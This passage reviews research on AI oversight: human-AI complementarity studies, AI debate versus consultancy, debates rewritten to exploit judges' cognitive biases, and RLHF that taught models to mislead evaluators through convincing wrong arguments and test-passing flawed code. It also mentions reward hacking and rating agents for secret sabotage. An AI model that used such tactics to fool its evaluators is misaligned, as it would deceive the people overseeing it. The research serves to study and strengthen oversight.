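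The formula shows why this advantage shrinks as the model improves. With *k* at 0.43, people gain 18 points over a model that is right 57% of the time, 4 points over one that is right 90% of the time, and less than 1 point over one that is right 98% of the time. The real decline would probably be faster, because a better model is likely to have learned many of the facts that people know, and people who give it harder questions will know fewer of the answers.

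The participants had not read the stories, so prior knowledge cannot explain the gain on them. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on the stories. Participants often asked the model for quotations, which suggests that it helped them find the relevant passage, much as debaters did for judges who could not see the text. This kind of help can still work as models become more capable, but it requires a source that the person can check.

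### Questions on which people had little to add

Recchia and colleagues used questions on law, medicine and Lojban that most people could not answer, so that prior knowledge would not give participants an advantage. In their first experiment, described earlier, participants who talked to GPT-3.5 were more accurate than the unaided baseline but no more accurate than if they had deferred to the model, even though a tutorial had taught them the strategies that participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment had found useful.

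Half of the 192 participants read two arguments the model had written, one for each answer, before questioning it, a setup similar to a one-round debate. These participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who saw no arguments, but the difference in how much the two groups improved was not statistically clear. Telling people they could earn a bonus made no clear difference either.

When the model's direct answer was wrong, reading the arguments for both sides made participants more accurate than the others (p < 0.001), and it did not lead them to reject more right answers. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar improvement with model judges, but those judges also accepted fewer right answers. Recchia and colleagues had not planned their analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

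The model was wrong on one question in four, so even a 16-point rise in the catch rate would have raised overall accuracy by only four points.

Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right. Successful questioning accounted for 40 of these correct answers, or about 21% of the 192 cases, with people noticing contradictions or piecing together the right answer from several replies. In another 20 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. The remaining 12 had explanations such as a slip in entering the answer or a failure to learn anything useful.

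Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions will work on a model that deceives competently or holds consistent but false beliefs. Zhou and colleagues found self-consistent errors in stronger solvers, which supports this doubt.

### Online research that strengthened belief in wrong answers

The second experiment gave people more time and let them research the questions online without using AI. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, for at least $840. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each option, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and spent about 20 minutes on research. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its accuracy was again 75%.

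Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs in the options.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepting every GPT-4 answer | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and online research | 73% |
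| Online research without AI (10 people) | 73% |

The suggested questions did not improve accuracy. In the first of two waves, people who received them were slightly less accurate than those who did not (72% versus 74%, p = 0.027). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when people earned $15 for each right answer. Unlike the two-sided arguments in the first experiment, the suggested questions also did not make people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong.

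Poor suggestions may be part of the reason. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly would be likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs, seems to have done more harm. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. Many treated a lack of contradicting evidence as support. One participant who struggled to understand a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

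The ten people who worked without AI did about as well on average as people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers clustered around GPT-4's own score. The advice may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best ones. However, Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to the group without AI at random, and ten people are too few to be sure.

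In this experiment, seeing the model's answer did not beat either baseline. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods with lay people and two-option questions, and that their null results provide little evidence about stronger methods such as multi-round debates. They also say they know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a frontier model.

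### Giving people only the cases the AI was unsure about

People can improve accuracy even when the AI is better on average, provided they judge the cases where it is weak. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Human raters and an AI fact-checker each decided whether a sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared both sets of verdicts with reference labels from high-quality human raters.

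The AI fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, chose quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers combined several ratings per sentence by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers used the majority vote for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant improvement over the AI alone.

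People rated 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them, which accounts for the gain of about 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8). A larger gain would require people to do better on those sentences or the method to find more sentences on which people beat the AI.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain. This probably inflates the measured gain somewhat, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so human raters could not correct them with this method.

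### Evidence without the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues then looked for a form of help that would make people more accurate on the low-confidence sentences. This was a hard test because the AI was less accurate on these sentences than unaided people. One group of raters worked alone, and nine other groups saw different parts of the AI's output. Each group had about 72 people.

The most useful version showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations but hid its reasoning, verdict and confidence. When the hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

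Raters who saw the evidence together with the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly canceled out, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. Showing only the verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance. The verdict alone had a smaller effect that was not statistically clear.

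The difference probably arises because raters who see only quotations must draw their own conclusions, while raters given a verdict with reasons can accept it more easily than check it. The quotations can also be sound when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found good evidence and misread it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they classified the help as right or wrong by the AI's final verdict, not by the quality of each step, so the evidence-only raters may have seen good information in many of the cases counted as wrong.

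The researchers also tried a form of debate, showing raters two full AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This prevented over-reliance but did not improve accuracy, even when the AI was right. The raters had about twice as much to read as in the next longest version, and may have ignored the outputs. Nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

### How practice changed the results

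The researchers needed more ratings per sentence to use the evidence-only help in the combined method, so they repeated the experiment with that help and let everyone from the earlier experiments take part. The majority vote on the low-confidence sentences was now right 84.5% of the time. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

Some of the increase from 89.3% probably came from practice. In a later round, raters without help averaged 82.7% across all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and the combined method reached 90.3% with no assistance. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing raters the full output with the verdict and confidence score now made them significantly less accurate than raters without help.

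Inexperienced raters who were given only evidence from the AI did better than unaided raters, and their catch rate was no lower. This help beat deferring to the AI only when it was combined with the AI's own verdicts. When people rated every sentence with the AI's help, they did better than unaided people but no better than the AI.

The later round also shows that the value of advice depends on the gap in accuracy between the person and the AI. Better raters had less to gain from the AI's verdicts and more good judgments to lose. A stronger AI would shift the gap the other way. People would lose less accuracy on average by deferring to it, but they could improve on its verdicts in fewer cases, and the method would rely more on the AI's confidence to identify those cases.

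### Help with safety judgments

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters judged, among other things, whether a robot's plan was unsafe, whether a model had lied and whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging a task. The team chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for people to contribute. The 416 human raters made 35,613 judgments, and the team took the most common answer of three raters for each item.

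Some raters had no help, and others had one of two kinds:

- **Candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. Raters saw them in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini divided the item into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit these and answered the remaining questions themselves.

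The table compares each kind of help with the model that provided it. Gemini's own accuracy and the figures for items the AI got right follow from the paper's other results.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 65.3% | about 63% |
| People alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| When the AI was right: alone, with help | 76%, 84% | 78%, 89% |
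| When the AI was wrong: alone, with help | 36.7%, 20.6% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but people with help corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. With candidate answers, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right and fell by 16.1 points on the 34.7% it got wrong, a net loss of about 0.8 points (0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1). With subtasks, the gain on the items that Gemini got right outweighed the loss on the items it got wrong, and overall accuracy rose by 2 points.

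By the usual tests, candidate answers did not beat either baseline. Subtasks beat the unaided baseline and scored about one point higher than Gemini alone, but slightly lower than Sonnet alone. However, people became two fifths less accurate where Gemini was wrong.

The effects of help also varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions and by 6.2 points on detecting lies. People judging detailed robot plans identified 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, but 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. They became better at recognizing safe plans, so the help seems to have made them more willing to approve plans in general.

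### Why people with help made fewer corrections

Offering alternatives did not stop people from following the AI. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its candidate answers was right. Among raters who chose one of the candidates, only 11% picked the right one on the lie-detection task and 16% on a task about which of two replies people prefer, both worse than picking at random. The raters could not see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they cannot have been deferring to its ranking. More likely, they also found the answer or the reasons that Sonnet favored more convincing.

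The subtasks were meant to direct people to the parts the AI was unsure about, but often there were no such parts. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. People mostly reviewed a model's answers, much like the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment who started from a model's code review.

Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons, not estimates of the effect of assistance. They collected the data for each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. On the robot plans, only 11 people gave unaided ratings, compared with 21 and 43 for the two kinds of help, so the fall in the share of unsafe plans identified could partly reflect who took part. The two kinds of help also came from different models, so any difference between them could come from the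 method or the model.

The researchers classified the AI as right or wrong on each item by the answer that Sonnet or Gemini gave on its own, not by the advice that raters saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. The results therefore show that people's errors overlapped more with the models' errors, but not that people accepted a particular piece of wrong advice each time. The difference in search access could also explain part of the 26-point fall on factual questions, where the advice was probably worse than the answers that Sonnet gave with search.

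Despite these weaknesses, the pattern agrees with the experiments by Jain and colleagues, who knew exactly what advice each rater had seen. In both studies, showing people an AI's conclusions made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

### The difficulty of using independent judgments

The lost corrections matter because people and models make different mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. A perfect method for choosing between their answers would have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. People also gave a more independent second opinion than another model did, because their errors correlated at 0.41 with the models' errors, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60 with each other.

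Real methods for choosing between the answers achieved almost none of this potential. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

Jain and colleagues had succeeded with a similar idea, but on a single task and with an AI whose confidence closely tracked its accuracy. The confidence measures in the newer study were less informative. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini's confidence and 64% for agreement among the human raters.

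Helping the raters did not make the combination of human and AI answers more accurate. Raters who had worked through Gemini's subtasks were more confident, so the rule chose their answers more often, but combined accuracy was 0.5 points lower than with unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance. When raters were given candidate answers, using the rule to choose between the person and the AI did not recover all of the lost corrections.

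Shi and colleagues suggest two remedies: showing people evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, and asking for people's own judgment before showing them any advice. The second is easy to do and would at least preserve a record of people's independent judgments, but it may not prevent over-reliance. In both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave their own probabilities before they saw anything from the model, and they still moved towards its wrong answers.

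## Human judges' beliefs and biases in AI debates

Debate might make people less likely to accept a model's wrong answers, because a second model argues against each answer. But judges' own beliefs and the way an argument is presented can also influence their decisions. A judge who firmly believes something false may side with whichever debater agrees with that belief, and a judge with a predictable bias, such as trusting whoever speaks first, may favor a debater for reasons unrelated to the truth.

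Both problems could get worse as debaters become more capable, because they may also get better at working out what the judge wants to hear. In Khan and colleagues' study, debates helped human judges, but the debates were about invented characters, on whom the judges had no settled views. Three more recent experiments tested people on questions where their beliefs or biases could distort their judgment.

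### COVID-19 and climate claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were skeptical of the scientific consensus. The judges decided whether COVID-19 claims were true or false, and the researchers scored their answers against expert labels based on journal articles. A judge's general outlook did not determine their answer on every claim. For example, someone who believes that masks work could still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

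Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. They could question the models, which had reference sources to cite. Consultants argued for the right answer about half the time. The analysis covered 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate | Debate's final lead |
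|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4%, 55.9% | 64.2%, 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 59.3%, 64.3% | 62.0%, 69.0% | 4.7 points |
| All | 61.4%, 60.0% | 63.2%, 70.1% | 10.1 points |

Debate's lead over consultancy was about three times as large for mainstream judges as for skeptical judges. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate. However, the difference between the two groups' leads was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and neither was debate's lead among skeptical judges (p = 0.2).

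Firm beliefs were harder to correct. Judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 62% of debates when their initial confidence was below 40%, but in only 33% when it was at least 70%.

Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after debate than after consultancy, although they were overconfident in both. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always answered 50%.

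Rahman and colleagues also had people judge claims about climate change. Debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics, with the largest lead on COVID-19.

### Models given human-like personas

Rahman and colleagues repeated the COVID-19 experiment with GPT-4o as the judge. In some runs they gave it a persona that matched one of the human judges in age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. With debate, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges.

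The team suggests that persona judges could help supervise advanced models. That may be reasonable if the aim is accuracy, but the personas did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like people do. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts on 66.1% of debates with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% and unrelated mistakes would agree about 61% of the time (0.785 × 0.701 + 0.215 × 0.299), so most of the agreement could reflect both being right.

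In consultancy, personas did raise the models' agreement with human judges, from 52.2% to 64.7%. A persona can therefore make a model more like human judges under one protocol but not another, so testing a new protocol only on such models is risky.

### People who changed their minds and models that did not

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses topics on which people are likely to have weaker beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded early research and then abandoned the idea. Someone who thought nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft would tend to choose the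 false statement.

The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They had no text hidden from the judges, so any advantage over the judges came from what they knew and how well they argued. Each participant judged one session, and the researchers measured beliefs by asking participants to choose a statement before and after it. About half of the participants in each condition started with the correct general belief about the topic.

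With debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the debate group started unusually low, below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither increase was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three groups was about 10 points. Judging from the percentages, the main debate group had only about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80. With groups this small, the 9-point difference in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

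The researchers also tested whether a debate could correct a broader belief by asking another group about one statement before the debate and a related one afterwards. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, since the result was close to that of people tested on the debated statement. But 58.4% was not clearly better than guessing, and the comparison between the two groups had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

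### What the models did with the same debates

In one test, the model judges answered from their own knowledge. In the other, the researchers prompted them to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. The researchers also changed the internal activity of some open models to strengthen the assigned belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for people and for six of the eight models.

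| Judge | Own beliefs | Beliefs assigned in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3%, 57.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9%, 90.4% | 51.5%, 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9%, 96.0% | 52.5%, 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8%, 91.3% | 50.3%, 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4%, 84.9% | 53.8%, 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3%, 79.0% | 52.3%, 50.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3%, 47.5% | – |

The paper's title overstates the contrast. GPT-5.2 showed a statistically clear improvement when it used its own knowledge, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o when they had assigned beliefs. The other large models showed no clear change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, got much worse, and debate did not clearly help the other two small models.

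The larger models also had less room to improve than people did. Most of the facts were probably in their training data, and several models were right more than 85% of the time before the debate began, while people started near 50%.

Assigned beliefs had different effects from beliefs that people had formed themselves. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 false general beliefs, it chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% afterwards. With true beliefs, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Debate seems to have pushed the model further towards whatever belief it had been assigned.

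The prompt may explain this. Models were prompted to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a model might interpret these instructions as conflicting. A model that refused to change its answer could simply have been following the first instruction, in which case its refusal would reveal little about how a person with the same belief would react.

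Rahman and colleagues' persona judges were more accurate than the people they imitated, while the models with assigned beliefs often failed to correct errors that people might have corrected. A good or bad result with a weak model as judge therefore does not establish whether debate would work with people. This is a reason for caution in predicting what happens as the capability gap grows, because most of the evidence that accuracy rises with debaters' skill comes from model judges.

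### Whether several judges can correct one another

If judges' errors come from individual beliefs, a group vote should cancel some of them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a confidence-weighted vote of people's verdicts was 45.8% accurate before debate and 65.3% accurate after (p = 0.028). Letting people discuss the debate did not help further. In human-only groups, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

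Debate did not clearly improve the votes of panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them cancels few errors. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas. The researchers varied models and personas together, so the improvement could come from either.

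People can share biases too. A vote removes errors that differ from person to person, but it can't correct the error when a form of presentation sways most judges in the same direction.

### Debates written to exploit judges' biases

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested how much such a shared bias can matter, using four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Both debaters had the whole story and were not allowed to invent facts. The judges had not read the story.

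The researchers produced one ordinary debate for each story and 64 altered versions. In each altered version, they rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit one of four known biases in human judgment. They rewrote the side accusing the culprit in half of these versions and the other side in the rest. They analyzed verdicts from 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

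The changes shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The study therefore shows that such changes shift verdicts as a group, but not which ones do.

The researchers also selected the altered debates for effectiveness. They tested each one on six language models and kept it only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the altered side and none moved away. This suits a test of what a manipulative debater could achieve after searching for effective arguments, but it does not show how often debaters would argue this way without being told to.

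### Confidence and experience gave no protection

Judges were right only about 52% of the time, with almost no difference between ordinary and altered debates. This low accuracy may be due as much to the stories as to debate, since accuracy among the judges who explained their verdicts ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. The experiment also had no group that judged without debate or with a consultant, so it can't show whether debate helped or hurt.

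Confident judges were no more accurate than less confident ones. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the altered argument. This conflicts with *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which discarding judgments made with less than 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Judges' confidence may be a useful sign of accuracy in ordinary debates but a poor one when the case is misleading.

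Liu and colleagues also found that participants who reported more experience of judging debates, taking part in them or solving mysteries were no more accurate. Those most familiar with mysteries were right less often than those least familiar (42% against 58%). People who said they knew the bias in their debate sided with the altered argument just as often as people who did not.

Judges rarely recognized the manipulation. About 55% of those who read an altered debate reported noticing bias, but so did 49% of those who read an ordinary one. Only 30% could say which side had used it. Judges who reported bias in an altered debate chose the altered side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who did not, which might suggest that noticing a bias helps people resist it. However, the judges who reported bias were no better at identifying the altered side. The researchers also asked about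 bias only after the verdict, so judges may have been more likely to call a side biased because they had already rejected it.

The judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the first speaker. But they fixed the speaking order within each story, so that debater spoke first in two stories and second in two others, and the gap could come from one pair of stories being harder. The 8.6-point shift does not have this problem, because the researchers altered both sides equally often in every story.

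Judges who pay attention to physical evidence may be less likely to reach wrong verdicts. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave only other reasons. Most of this difference came from one story, in which marks on a carpet revealed the culprit. In the two hardest stories, judges almost never mentioned physical evidence. Even judges who relied on physical evidence usually sided with the altered argument when there was one.

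### How debate can help people and still be open to manipulation

These results are compatible because Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, while Liu and colleagues compared ordinary debates with altered ones. A method can improve people's judgment on average and still have a weakness that a debater can exploit.

Rahman and colleagues' judges were right in 70.1% of debates and 60.0% of consultancies. If only the debater on the wrong side used a manipulation that lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, accuracy in debates would fall to 61.5%, erasing nearly all of debate's lead. This is only a rough illustration, because the two studies used different tasks and a manipulative consultant might also mislead judges more than an ordinary one.

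If both debaters used the same tricks equally well, the effects should mostly cancel out. Liu and colleagues found about the same accuracy with and without the changes, so they saw no sign that the changes helped one side more than the other. The danger is greatest when a bias favors wrong answers. A popular misconception could have this effect, because the debater defending it can appeal to what the judge already believes. The theoretical work discussed later considers such systematic errors.

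The judges also had different ways to check what they read. Rahman and colleagues' judges could ask questions, and the debaters cited sources. Khan and colleagues' judges had a tool that confirmed quotations. Liu and colleagues' judges had only six finished speeches about evidence that supported more than one interpretation. These differences could explain some of the gap in accuracy, but no experiment has yet tested this by adding questions or verified quotations to the manipulated debates.

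### Whether models argue better for what they believe

Debate relies on the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion to test a related idea, that models argue better for positions they hold. They counted a model as believing an answer if it kept choosing that answer when they repeated and reworded the question. Of 300 questions, 145 passed this test for all four models.

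The models then debated one another, with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. They won more often when defending the answers they had chosen earlier. But when GPT-5-chat compared each model's arguments for and against that model's own view, it rated the arguments against as better, especially in clarity and relevance.

Carro and colleagues see the higher win rate as support for debate's basic assumption. This advantage would help judges if the debaters' beliefs were usually true, but if two copies of a model share a false belief, it would favor the wrong answer. The experiment can't show how often either happens, because it used questions of opinion, which have no answer key. Training may also have taught the models to argue more readily for some positions than for others, much as Khan and colleagues' debaters tended to concede when they had to defend falsehoods.

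The models also tended to choose the side a judge would favor when the researchers described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's view. Actual judges did not play these roles, so the experiment does not show whether the tactic worked. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, telling debaters about the judge's persona did not lower accuracy, but both debaters had the same information.

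### Persuasion with and without an opponent

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford released a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, whose title states its main finding. The finding matters to anyone who takes advice from a single model, because a persuasive model can still be wrong. It does not settle whether debate works, because judges' accuracy in a debate also depends on how much of an advantage a debater gets from defending the right answer.

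The figures below, from Rahman and colleagues' data, directly compare consultancies and debates for judges with mainstream views. In both, a copy of GPT-4o argued against the judge's first answer, but in the debates a second copy defended it. The debate figures are calculated from the shares of sessions that the researchers report.

| Judge's first answer | Switched after consultancy | Switched after debate |
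|---|---|---|
| Right | 61% | 13% |
| Wrong | 78% | 43% |

A consultant arguing alone talked judges out of a right answer more than half of the time. Adding an opponent cut this rate by 48 percentage points, but also made judges about 35 points less likely to give up a wrong answer. Debate therefore made judges harder to persuade in both directions, but it reduced harmful changes of mind more than helpful ones.

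The net effect of debate depends on how often judges start out right. If a share *q* of judges begin with the right answer, their expected final accuracy after a debate is 0.87*q* + 0.43 × (1 − *q*). Judges would be more accurate with a consultant who always argued for the truth, but a judge who could identify such a consultant would not need a debate. The comparison also comes from a single model, GPT-4o. A stronger model would probably be more persuasive when arguing alone, and no one has measured whether an equally strong opponent would offset that added persuasiveness.

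## What happens when models are trained against their evaluator

In most of the experiments so far, models were prompted to argue or give advice, and the evaluator's verdicts did not affect their later behavior. Training against an evaluator uses its verdicts to update the model, and over thousands of repetitions the model learns to produce whatever the evaluator approves, including wrong answers.

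Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a misleading move that always fools the evaluator. An experiment with a few hundred prompted answers may never include one. If a debater picks the most persuasive of 16 drafts, as in the study by Khan and colleagues, fewer than 2% of the sets of drafts would contain the move. During training, the model will eventually produce the move, be rewarded for it and use it more often. The model then earns more reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking.

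During training, the model's own accuracy can rise while the evaluator's falls, or the other way round.

### RLHF that raised approval but not correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and had people judge their answers from before and after training. On QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, who could see the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On APPS, a set of programming problems, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

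People are too slow to score every answer during training, so the team used automated substitutes. For the stories, one reward model imitated human verdicts from the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, and a second, more general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 versus 0.63).

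The model's accuracy barely changed in any of the three setups. The table shows the accuracy of people's verdicts, which is one minus the error rate that the paper reports.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluator accuracy before and after | False positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 57.1%, 41.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 59.2%, 51.8% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
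| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 68.7%, 54.3% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in the false positive rate as 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points. In relative terms, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 60% on both tasks.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed cannot explain the increase. Evaluators also tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the stories, spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators made more errors when judging the trained model (71% and 76% of them on the stories, and 90% on the programs).

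On the stories, the trained model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and selected or invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. A detector based on a model's internal activity did hardly better than chance on these programs, although it works almost perfectly on models deliberately built to write flawed code.

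The team also trained models with rewards based on the true answers. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the damage came from flaws in the reward rather than from this kind of training.

### Criticism of the training setup

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after inspecting the code and rerunning part of the experiment. They found that the reward models had scored answers about the stories without seeing the stories, so the models could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against them.

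The model in training had not seen much of the stories either, because the code cut them from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. With so little of the story, a model can do little more than guess and defend its guess well. In the rerun, the trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

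Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the general reward model the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests doesn't fit that explanation well. When they hid the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy fell back almost to chance, yet the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The newer model or the different prompt must therefore account for part of the change. The test does show that the original result is fragile.

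In reply to an earlier version of the criticism, the original team argued that many developers without the computing power of the largest laboratories also cut off long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, as in earlier debate experiments. They stood by their claim that the models had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in those earlier experiments had help from verified quotations or an opposing debater, and the reward model had neither. The original paper also does not mention that long texts were cut off or that the story was withheld.

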